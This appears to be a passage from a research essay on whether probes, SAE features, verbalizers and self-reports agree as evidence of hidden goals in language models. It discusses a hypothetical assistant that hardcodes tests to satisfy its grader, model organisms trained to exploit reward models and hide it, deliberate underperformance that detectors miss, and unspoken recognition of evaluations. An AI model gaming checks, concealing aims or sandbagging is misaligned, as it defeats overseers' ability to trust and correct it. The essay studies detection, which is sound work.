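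As a stricter control, the developers could run the same transcript through a version of the assistant saved before its training with the grader, much as researchers have compared SAEs trained with and without the documents that reveal a model's implanted goal. If the probe and the verbalizer gave the same answers for both versions, the text would be the likelier source of their agreement. If both methods' answers changed, the text could not be responsible for the difference. The developers would have to check that the methods also work on the earlier version, because training can rotate directions inside the network, and a probe that doesn't activate on that version may not match the concept there.

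## Do the methods agree when they are compared concept by concept?

A text-only baseline can show that agreement about the grader comes from the transcript's topic. Scoring several concepts at once gives another check. If a probe and a verbalizer agree because both detect the assistant's aim, the probe's score for the aim should correlate more strongly with the verbalizer's score for the aim than with the verbalizer's score for any other concept. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to make this comparison for psychological tests, where the traits were attributes of people and the methods were procedures such as questionnaires and ratings by acquaintances.

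### A matrix of three concepts and three methods

Suppose the developers of the invoice assistant score 200 transcripts for three concepts: an aim to satisfy the grader (G), a belief that the conversation is a test (T), and doubt that the code is correct (D). A probe, a set of labelled features and a verbalizer each score every transcript for all three concepts, so each transcript has nine scores. The verbalizer's score could be the share of sampled tokens whose descriptions mention the concept. The matrix shows the correlation between each pair of scores across the transcripts, using invented numbers.

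| | Probe G | Probe T | Probe D | Features G | Features T | Features D | Verbalizer G | Verbalizer T | Verbalizer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe G | (0.90) | | | | | | | | |
| Probe T | 0.20 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
| Probe D | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.90) | | | | | | |
| Features G | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.70) | | | | | |
| Features T | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.20 | (0.70) | | | | |
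| Features D | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.70) | | | |
| Verbalizer G | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.80) | | |
| Verbalizer T | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Verbalizer D | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets, on the reliability diagonal, are correlations between a method's scores and those from a repeat of the same method, such as a probe refitted on fresh examples. The bold numbers, on the validity diagonals, are correlations between two different methods scoring the same concept. The values of 0.20 and 0.30 just below the reliability diagonal come from one method scoring two different concepts, so they show the influence of a shared method. The verbalizer has the highest of these values, perhaps because it describes some transcripts more dramatically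 than others, whatever the concept.

Campbell and Fiske compare the cells in four ways. The validity values should be well above zero. Each should exceed the values in its row and column where both the concept and the method differ (0.60 against 0.10). Each should also exceed the values where one method scores two concepts (0.60 against 0.20 or 0.30). The concepts should be related in the same way whichever methods score them. For example, if G is closer to T than to D for the probe, it should be closer to T for the verbalizer too. They thought that in research on individual differences, the validity values usually did not exceed the same-method values.

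Noise also limits how high a validity value can be. If two methods have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and their random errors are unrelated, their scores can correlate at most at

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

For the probe and the features, the limit is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.7} = 0.79$, so the observed 0.60 is about three quarters of that limit.

### Agreement on every concept at once

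If all nine scores mostly followed the amount of talk about tests in the transcript, the reliabilities and validity values could stay the same while every other cell rose.

| Kind of cell | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, same concept (reliability) | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Different methods, same concept (validity) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Same method, different concepts | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
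| Different methods, different concepts | 0.10 | 0.60 |

A developer who looked only at the scores for the grader aim would report the same agreement of 0.60 in both cases. In the second matrix, however, the probe's score for the grader aim also correlates at 0.60 with the verbalizer's score for doubt about the code. The methods do measure something in common, but their agreement is no evidence that they are measuring the aim rather than the doubt.

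AI benchmarks already show this kind of pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Rankings on capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly between concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within one. Some benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than benchmarks that shared a concept. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than with those on the other bias benchmarks.

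High correlations between concepts can reflect a real relationship rather than a measurement fault. For example, a stronger model may be better at both reasoning and recall. Similarly, an assistant that aims to satisfy a grader probably also believes that somebody is testing it, so G and T should correlate somewhat. The developers therefore need at least one concept in the matrix that has no plausible link to the aim.

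### Ratings and probes before and after a question

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) is the most complete comparison of self-reports with probes, and it measures four concepts in the same conversations. Eight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday ones, such as repairing a tap. The researchers chose the other 40 to bring out a particular state, with topics such as another failed job application.

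The four concepts were wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences, and use these words as names for directions. To build each mean-difference probe, they had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, for example once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. They also scaled down the entries that vary most, because in some models a single entry would otherwise dominate the direction.

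Two checks of the probes didn't involve self-reports. In the first, the models were steered along each probe's direction, and a separate language model judged which responses better expressed the intended state. The judge chose correctly in 63% to 97% of cases, with a median of 82%. In the second, the models were told to express a state, the instruction was removed from the context, and the responses were scored. The scores had the right order for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant for 31.

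For the self-report, they asked the model after each reply to rate, for example, "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". They asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so no question affected a later turn. If $p(i)$ is the probability that the model gives to answering with the digit $i$, the rating is

$$r = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p(i)$$

This uses more information than a single sampled digit. The researchers then compared the rating with the probe's score at several points. The association in the table is how many standard deviations the rating changes when the probe's score changes by one, after removing the general drift over the conversation.

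| Where the probe is applied | Average association, across the four concepts | Positive and significant |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 | 13 of 32 pairs |
| First token of the answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 | 19 of 32 pairs |
| First token of the next ordinary reply | −0.02 to 0.04 | not given |

The rating barely follows the probe score from before the question. Even among the 13 significant pairs, that score explains an average of 2.0% of the variation in the rating, compared with 13.6% among the 19 pairs after the question. Over the ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell.

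The question itself shifts the activations substantially. The researchers compared the probe's score at the start of the answer with its score at the start of the next ordinary reply, and found a median shift of 3.1 standard deviations, relative to the normal variation between ordinary replies. A question about the length of the previous response, which mentions no feelings, produced the same median shift. All the questions used one template and asked for a single digit, so the shift may come largely from the format.

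Steering a model along the probe's direction changed its rating as expected for 25 of the 32 pairs, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the concept. The models therefore seem to use these directions when they produce a rating, although they mostly use the state after the question.

The ratings do worse when compared across concepts. If each rating measured its own concept, its closest match after the question should be that concept's probe. This happened in only 9 of 32 cases, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. Wellbeing accounts for five of the nine. Yet in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Across all the pairs, ratings matched their own probes more closely than they would if the probes were shuffled, so they are somewhat specific,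 but not enough to identify the concept.

The ratings also show the influence of a shared method. Ratings of different concepts in the same turn had an average correlation of 0.23, while the average correlation between the probes' scores for different concepts was −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. The calculations differ slightly, but 0.23 is more than twice the strongest average link between a rating and its own probe before the question. A general tendency to give high or low numbers would produce this pattern. The models' ratings of themselves were also almost as closely linked to their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as to their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44).

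Larger models' ratings of different concepts were less alike, but they didn't better match the model's state before the question or the probe for the concept being rated. Frontier models may behave differently, because the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters and the study used compressed models and only one wording per concept.

Martorell and Bianchi argue that the ratings are mainly at fault, because the probes passed their checks. Those checks show that the probes detect the emotion a response expresses, which may differ from whatever state the model would be reporting. The researchers accept this but reply that a self-report is a poor measure if it doesn't even follow the tone of the model's last response. It is safer to conclude that the two methods usually measure different things, and that their stronger agreement after the question is hard to interpret. At that point, the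 probe scores an activation from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly detect the rating the model is about to give.

The developers of the invoice assistant should therefore score the probe on the assistant's original reply, before they ask the assistant about its aim. Activation verbalizers avoid this problem because questions go to the verbalizer and don't change the assistant's activations.

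### Answers when asked and remarks when unasked

Self-reports can also conflict with what a model writes unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how often two Anthropic models recognised that they were being evaluated. It asked them after the interaction and also counted how often they mentioned this without being asked. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the results from an Anthropic document.

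| Model | Recognised an evaluation when asked | Mentioned it unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Opus 4.6 looks much more aware of evaluations than Opus 4.5 when researchers ask, and much less aware when they wait for the model to bring them up. Opus 4.5's two rates are close, but they could come from different conversations, so they don't show that the methods agree case by case.

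The gap in Opus 4.6 has two likely explanations. The model may recognise many evaluations while it works but not mention them, or it may put the clues together only when asked. The shifts Martorell and Bianchi measured are a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a drop in spontaneous remarks doesn't show whether a model recognises evaluations silently or not at all.

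The rate when asked is also a hit rate, so interpreting it requires the false-alarm rate. If Opus 4.6 had also become more likely to call ordinary conversations evaluations, some of the rise from 12.5% to 45.5% would reflect a greater tendency to say yes. Activations from the original interaction could in principle be used to answer the question, but Donnelly and colleagues found that probes and activation oracles did this unreliably on a model organism.

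### Descriptions, features and probes

Comparing internal methods with one another avoids the effects of asking the model a question, but it has other limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between descriptions and SAE features even though the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate throughout training.

Both results can be true because a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still matches a broad feature for Korean history. A matching feature is therefore evidence that a description has the right theme, but much weaker evidence for its details, and a goal is usually one of those details. For example, the feature "overstated claims of success" would equally support describing the invoice assistant as trying to fool its grader, as careless, or as too optimistic.

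Developers who repeat this comparison should also match each description against the features from an unrelated transcript, which fills in the cells for different concepts. If features from the correct transcript support 80% of the claims and features from the unrelated one support 70%, only 10 percentage points of the agreement are specific to the activation that the verbalizer described.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a check of this kind in one of their case studies. They examined five transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language the model later used well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the verbalizer had just tended to mention foreign languages, the other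 counts would have risen too.

In another case, the agreement with SAE features was specific enough to be useful. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each SAE feature influenced an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's result. This corroborates the descriptions' account of where the answer came from. The descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, which features for digits can't corroborate.

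In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features add anything to an ordinary probe. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They fitted ordinary classifiers to activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B and others to a small set of SAE features, usually the 16 or 128 whose average strength differed most between the two classes. Then they imitated a researcher who tries every classifier and keeps the one that does best on validation data.

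SAE classifiers won on 14 of the 113 tasks when this researcher could also choose them, but average performance on new data fell slightly. They didn't help on average when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, and they often did worse when new texts differed in style or language from the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues also couldn't build a combination of classifiers that consistently benefited from including SAE ones.

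That last result is the most relevant to agreement, because combining two classifiers tends to help if both are accurate and make different mistakes. The lack of a gain suggests that the SAE classifiers mostly repeated the mistakes of the ordinary ones, or were too weak to correct them. Either way, a positive result from an SAE classifier adds little to one from a good probe. The study covers the SAEs available in early 2025 and classifiers trained on labels, so it doesn't test whether SAEs can find unexpected concepts.

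Methods that rank features can also agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) fitted classifiers to the SAE features of GPT-2 Small, an old 124-million-parameter model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They compared three attribution methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a classifier's output, with the weights the classifier gave the features. When the classifier was a small neural network, the three methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but at most 0.04 with the weights.

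To find out which ranking was right, the researchers turned up each feature and measured how far GPT-2's preference moved between the words "wonderful" and "awful". The clearest result came from a linear classifier, for which the three attribution methods are mathematically identical. The classifier's weights predicted the direction of a feature's effect fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41, while the attribution scores had a correlation of −0.05. The attribution scores were better at predicting the size of the effect (0.26 against 0.10). On direction, three of the four methods therefore agreed on the wrong ranking, but they agreed because they were the same calculation. This is one task on a small model, and most of the other correlations with measured effects were not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

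### Features from another training run

SAE training starts from random numbers, so the reliability diagonal needs its own measurements for SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three random starting points each. On many standard quality scores, the best variant was different for each starting point. The variants differed by clearly more than training noise on only 7 of 34 scores.

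The scores also agreed less with one another when the SAEs were similar. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for four very different SAEs but 0.08 for similar ones. Two settings of the same probing score, which differ only in how many features the probe may use, ranked the similar SAEs in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4. A researcher using one of these scores to choose an SAE could pick a different one after changing the random start.

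Chanin's results concern scores for whole SAEs, and individual features may be more or less stable than those scores. The developers can test the "overstated claims of success" feature by training a second SAE from another starting point and looking for a feature with a similar direction. If none appears, the feature may be a product of one training run, and its agreement with the probe would be weak evidence.

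### Concepts that occur together

Some of the high values between concepts arise because the concepts occur together in the data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They made two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together to a chosen degree, then trained probes and SAEs on the activations of two small models.

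Probes isolated each concept better than SAEs did, but probes and most SAEs got worse once the correlation between the two concepts passed about 0.5. One SAE design, the sparse shift autoencoder, did not get worse until the two concepts' values always occurred together.

In the invoice assistant developers' transcripts, the correlation between gaming and talk of tests could easily exceed 0.5. If 90% of the transcripts with gamed checks discuss tests and 20% of the honest ones do, the correlation is 0.70. Adding honest transcripts about testing, so that 60% of the honest ones discuss tests, lowers it to 0.35. This would make the probe more specific. It would also make the matrix more informative, because the data alone would no longer lead us to expect high values between G and talk of tests.

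Mueller and colleagues also found that most features corresponded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. But turning up a feature for one concept had effects on unrelated concepts that typically added up to three or four times the effect on the intended one. If the developers turn up a feature for the grader aim and see more gamed checks, they should also measure whether the replies change in tone, length or subject.

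### What a disagreement can reveal

The pattern of disagreement across the matrix can help the developers find its cause.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A method disagrees with a repeat of itself | Noise | Add examples or average several runs before comparing methods |
| Two methods agree only after a question | The question changed the state, or the probe detects the answer | Score the activations from before the question |
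| One method disagrees with the others on every concept | A fault in that method | Check it on concepts with known answers |
| Two methods agree on most concepts but not on one | They define that concept differently, or one of them is wrong about it | Examine the transcripts where they differ |

When two measures share a name, it is easy to miss that they define the concept differently. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept were often only weakly correlated. They note that a benchmark may be invalid, or that two benchmarks may define the concept in different but reasonable ways. A probe for "aims to satisfy the grader" trained on gamed tests may likewise differ from a self-report about what the assistant was trying to achieve because the two define the goal differently.

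Disagreement on one concept matters most when the developers suspect that the assistant is hiding something. Suppose its self-reports correlate with the probe at 0.55 for belief that it is being tested and 0.50 for doubt about its code, but at only 0.05 for the grader aim. The assistant can evidently report some of its states, so the low correlation for the grader aim needs its own explanation. The assistant might be concealing the aim, or the probe might be detecting the topic of the conversation. The developers can look at the transcripts where the probe detected the aim and the assistant denied it. If the code in those transcripts works for ordinary invoices, the probe is probably wrong. If the code handles only the test file, the denials are harder to believe, although an assistant could also game a check without being able to report why.

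A mismatch between a model's self-reports and the probes about a goal can be evidence of concealment only if the two match on harmless concepts. In the models that Martorell and Bianchi studied, the match was so weak, even for interest and focus, that such a mismatch would be no evidence of concealment.

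## Does agreement track the truth where the truth is known?

Testing whether agreement between methods is a sign of truth requires models whose properties are known, because comparing the methods with one another cannot show which is right. Nobody knows the invoice assistant's real goal, so it is unsuitable. Model organisms come closest to meeting the requirement, because researchers deliberately trained each one to have a certain property. With enough organisms that have the property and enough models that lack it, researchers can count each method's hits and false alarms, and how often two methods make the same mistake.

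### How well is the answer known?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. In one behaviour, similar to the invoice assistant's, the model hardcodes test cases for impossible problems and presents the result as a complete solution. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one method that rewarded unrevealing answers and another that also penalised confessions.

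All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did, but that is a low bar. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench organisms against stricter criteria fixed in advance. An organism had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and its rate had to exceed ordinary Qwen3-14B's by a margin whose 95% interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. The other six may show their behaviour on different prompts, but a method that finds nothing in them may be right.

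Model organisms can also have unintended properties. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that a mistake in their data had taught some models to continue past the end of their answer and write the user's next message. The worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of responses to a set of test prompts, and in 0.6% after they corrected the data and retrained it. An auditor who reported this habit would have described the model correctly but received no credit, because the benchmark counts only the planted behaviour.

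### Trained-in and natural properties

A planted property may be easier to read than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas an aim that emerges over long ordinary training may be more diffuse. Training on documents that describe the behaviour makes it easier still to read, because the model learns words for it. The researchers' auditing agent found the hidden behaviours 51.3% of the time, averaged over its tools, in models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It found them 22.2% of the time in models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training.

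That second figure also shows that a model organism trained to deny its aim under questioning can be harder to interpret than a natural model. As far as its developers know, the invoice assistant has had no such training.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, ran an experiment that bears on which effect is larger. An introspection adapter is a small set of added weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours when asked, so it is a trained form of self-report. The researchers made several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and trained one adapter across them to minimise

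$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the change in weights that gives version $i$ its behaviour, and $A$ is the adapter. $x$ is a general question, such as whether the model does anything unusual on certain prompts, and $y$ is a true description of the behaviour. Since $A$ is the same for every version, it can succeed only by bringing out what $\Delta_i$ added.

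The researchers tested this on two AuditBench behaviours, one of them the hardcoded test cases. When asked directly, the models never described either behaviour. With the adapter, they did so in 22% and 26% of answers. The researchers then repeated the test with the behaviour already in the model before they trained the adapter, which is closer to how a developer would examine a finished model. The rates fell to 8% and 10%. Two behaviours is a small sample, but the drop suggests that tests on model organisms overstate how well this method works.

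### A model trained to exploit its reward model

Most model organisms have habits rather than goals. The best-known exception, built by Marks and colleagues in 2025, aims to please reward models, which are networks trained to imitate human ratings and whose scores are used to train language models. The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, while others were harmful, such as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

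Bricken and colleagues later had a language-model agent audit this organism. The agent could find the hidden aim with an SAE trained on the organism's own data, including the invented documents, but it failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an SAE of the kind that succeeded may work as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. In their own audit, they therefore trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder only on generic text, at the same layer, just before the model's midpoint. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could succeed without any access to the model organism's training data. The SAE did not reliably help, because its features covered single habits. The natural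 language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on a replica of the organism built from Llama 3.3 70B. With the adapter, the replica's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with 2 without it, but never disclosed that the replica was optimising for reward-model scores.

| Method | Did its training text include the invented documents? | What it pointed to |
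|---|---|---|
| SAE | Yes | The aim |
| SAE | No | Single habits |
| Natural language autoencoder, layer just before the midpoint | No, though the model it was copied from had learned them | The aim |
| Natural language autoencoder, layer two-thirds of the way through | No, with the same qualification | Single habits |
| Introspection adapter (on the replica) | No, with the same qualification | 16 of 52 preferences |

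The aim was real in every row, but three of the five list only habits, so a majority vote would have missed it. An SAE learns features for concepts that occur often in its training text. If it has no feature for the aim, its list will omit the aim even when the model has it, so the omission gives the developers almost no evidence either way.

A blank feature list is weak evidence against an aim if the dictionary may lack a feature for it. As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 30% chance that the dictionary contains such a feature, and that the feature would be active in 80% of models with the aim and 20% of models without it. The list would then be blank for 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76% of models with the aim and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 94% of the others. The Bayes factor is 0.76/0.94 = 0.81, so a blank list barely lowers the odds that a model has the aim. If the dictionary were certain to contain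 the feature, the factor would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which is substantial evidence against the aim. Developers who want to treat a blank as evidence that the aim is absent should first show that the method can detect the concept somewhere.

Shared training data can also produce success that won't transfer to other models. The organism and the first SAE were both trained on documents that describe the reward-model story. If the developers had also drawn a probe's examples from those documents, all the methods would have agreed on the right answer. No such documents describe the invoice assistant, so a perfect record on the organism would be weak evidence of how well the same methods work on the assistant.

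The autoencoder's success is more impressive, but it raises a similar worry. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the organism, which had learned the documents, and its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the training drawing out knowledge that the model really had, which seems right. But a model can know about reward-model errors without trying to exploit them. The natural control is a copy of the organism that learned the documents but never received the second stage of training. If its verbalizer also labelled a chocolate recipe as a case of reward-model bias, the method would be detecting knowledge of the documents rather than an aim to exploit the errors.

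### Tools that fail on the same models

AuditBench gives a broader view because it covers many behaviours. Its auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under study. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent one extra tool at a time, ran it 16 times on each model, and counted a run as a success if any of its ten final guesses captured the hidden behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which prompted the model to continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. This tool worked best on models trained on documents, the format it imitates. Tools that use the model's internals helped less. Five such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

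Two of the behaviours suggest that internal methods succeed and fail together. One group of models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. On a document-trained version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. Another group gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped with this group, but the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it could have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. If the developers had used only an SAE and an oracle, they would have found nothing with either, probably for the same reason, since both tools read activations from the same generic prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour.

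The worst case of shared failure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, where one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. According to Shenoy and colleagues, none of ten detection methods, from prompting to probes to further training, did so reliably. The introspection adapter did give a signal. On two of these models, it reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers, compared with 15.8% on similar AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform. A single such report therefore has a Bayes factor of about 2.

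The 15.8% is part of a wider problem. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter often invents behaviours of the kinds it saw in training, especially when applied to a model with no planted behaviour. Its answers also depend on the mix of training examples. When the training set included models with harmless specialities, the adapters' average success rate at describing the AuditBench behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour. An adapter trained mostly on bad behaviour would presumably predict harm too often, and it could then agree with a suspicious developer simply because of its training.

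Shenoy and colleagues also report the highest success rate on AuditBench, 59% for an agent with the adapter against 53% for the next-best tool. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool. The two teams may also have used different versions of the models, since Sheshadri's team retrained some of them after finding the data mistake.

Sometimes a method gave the agent a good clue and the agent failed to use it. On a model that hardcodes test cases, the SAE returned features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty misled the agent, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

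### A marker for unspoken recognition

The model organisms so far each have a property that is the same in every conversation, but a model may recognise a test on one prompt and not on the next. To study this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add an innocuous marker to its final answer when it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention the recognition in its reasoning. The marker labels each conversation, and they tested whether interpretability methods could predict it from activations recorded before it appeared.

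They tried ten linear probes, an activation oracle and 22 readouts from the Jacobian Lens, a technique that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say later. They built every method on the original model so that none could learn what the marker meant. The table gives the best version of each method, using activations from just before the model starts to reason. The score is the chance that the method ranks a marked conversation above an unmarked one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

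| Prompts | Best probe | Best Jacobian Lens readout | Best activation oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning benchmark | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests with added test cues | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Agent tasks with hints of a test | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

None of the three methods is reliable, and these figures are biased upward because the researchers picked the best lens and oracle readouts by their scores on these same four sets. Without the oracle's special training, the same oracle readout scored 0.36, but the best of 18 readouts scored 0.58, so the training added little.

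All three methods do fairly well on the reasoning benchmark, but their agreement there may not be corroboration, because they could all have picked up the wording of the prompts. Each prompt begins with one of two words, and knowing which one predicts the marker with a score of 0.97. A reader with no access to activations would therefore have scored higher than all three methods. On the agent tasks, all three are close to guessing.

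A direction can also influence the marker without predicting it. One probe came from 16 pairs of sentences, such as one telling the model that it is talking to a real user and another that it is talking to an evaluator. Its median score was 0.49. Steering the organism along that direction raised the marker's rate on a set of harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. A successful steering test therefore doesn't show that a probe's score can distinguish one conversation from another.

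Poor scores count against the methods only if the marker is a good label. Donnelly and colleagues found that telling the organism it was not being evaluated cut the marker's rate to below 1% on every set where they tried it, so the marker does follow the idea of evaluation. But it follows only one kind of recognition. Over 3,176 prompts, the marker correlated with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test (rank correlation 0.42), but not with remarks that the user seemed to be probing the model (−0.09). On agent tasks it rarely appeared, even when the system prompt stated that an evaluation was under way. The marker is also visible, so the recognition isn't fully hidden, and all the results come from one organism with one training recipe.

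Some of the methods' apparent errors may thus be errors in the label. Suppose the organism suspects that a harmful request is a trap but omits the marker, because it learned to use the marker mainly for exam-style questions. A probe that correctly detected the suspicion would be scored as wrong. Scores might be higher on an organism with a cleaner label, though the researchers consider their organism an easy test because it relies on conspicuous cues.

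### Themes, names and details

The input text is another known answer that descriptions can be checked against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions from their Opus 4.6 verbalizer into claims, sort the claims by specificity into themes, entities and details, and judge whether the text supported them. For a passage on Korean history, a theme would be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, an entity would be a named king, and a detail would be an alleged quotation. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details.

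They also found that claims that recurred over the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction of the activation more than deleting a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

These results concern claims about the text. A claim such as "written to look correct to whoever checks it" is about the model, and the researchers say their results don't cover such claims. The higher accuracy of claims about themes doesn't show that claims about goals are accurate, because a theme is what a passage is about, and the verbalizer learned to describe passages. The experiment with false summaries also showed that a verbalizer can keep making untrue claims while its reconstructions stay good.

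The same study measured how often SAE features supported the verbalizer's claims and how often those claims were false, but it reports the two results separately, so it doesn't show how often features supported the false claims. Feature support corroborates a claim only to the extent that features support true claims more often than false ones. Suppose that 60% of claims are true, and that features support 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. A supported claim then has a 63% chance of being true, only slightly higher than the 60% chance for any claim.

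### Counting the joint errors

The other studies have the same gap.

| Study | Known answer | What it scores | Does it count shared errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Planted behaviour | An agent's success with each tool on each model | No, though the results for each model would allow a rough count of shared misses |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Planted behaviour | An agent's success with the adapter and with rival tools | No |
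| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, audit | Planted aim | An agent's success with different sets of tools | No |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, claims | Input text | Accuracy of claims, and support from SAE features | No |
| Donnelly and colleagues | Marker | Each method's ranking score on each set of prompts | No |

So the main results show how good each method is, not whether agreement between two of them tracks the truth. AuditBench is also limited because every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so its success rates measure hits but not false alarms.

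A report of joint errors could be short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developers run a probe and a verbalizer on 100 model organisms trained to satisfy a grader, and on 100 controls doing honest work on similar tasks that often mention tests.

| Verdicts | Organisms with the aim | Controls | Bayes factor | Bayes factor if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 70 | 14 | 5.0 | 16 |
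| Probe yes, verbalizer no | 10 | 6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Probe no, verbalizer yes | 10 | 6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Both no | 10 | 74 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

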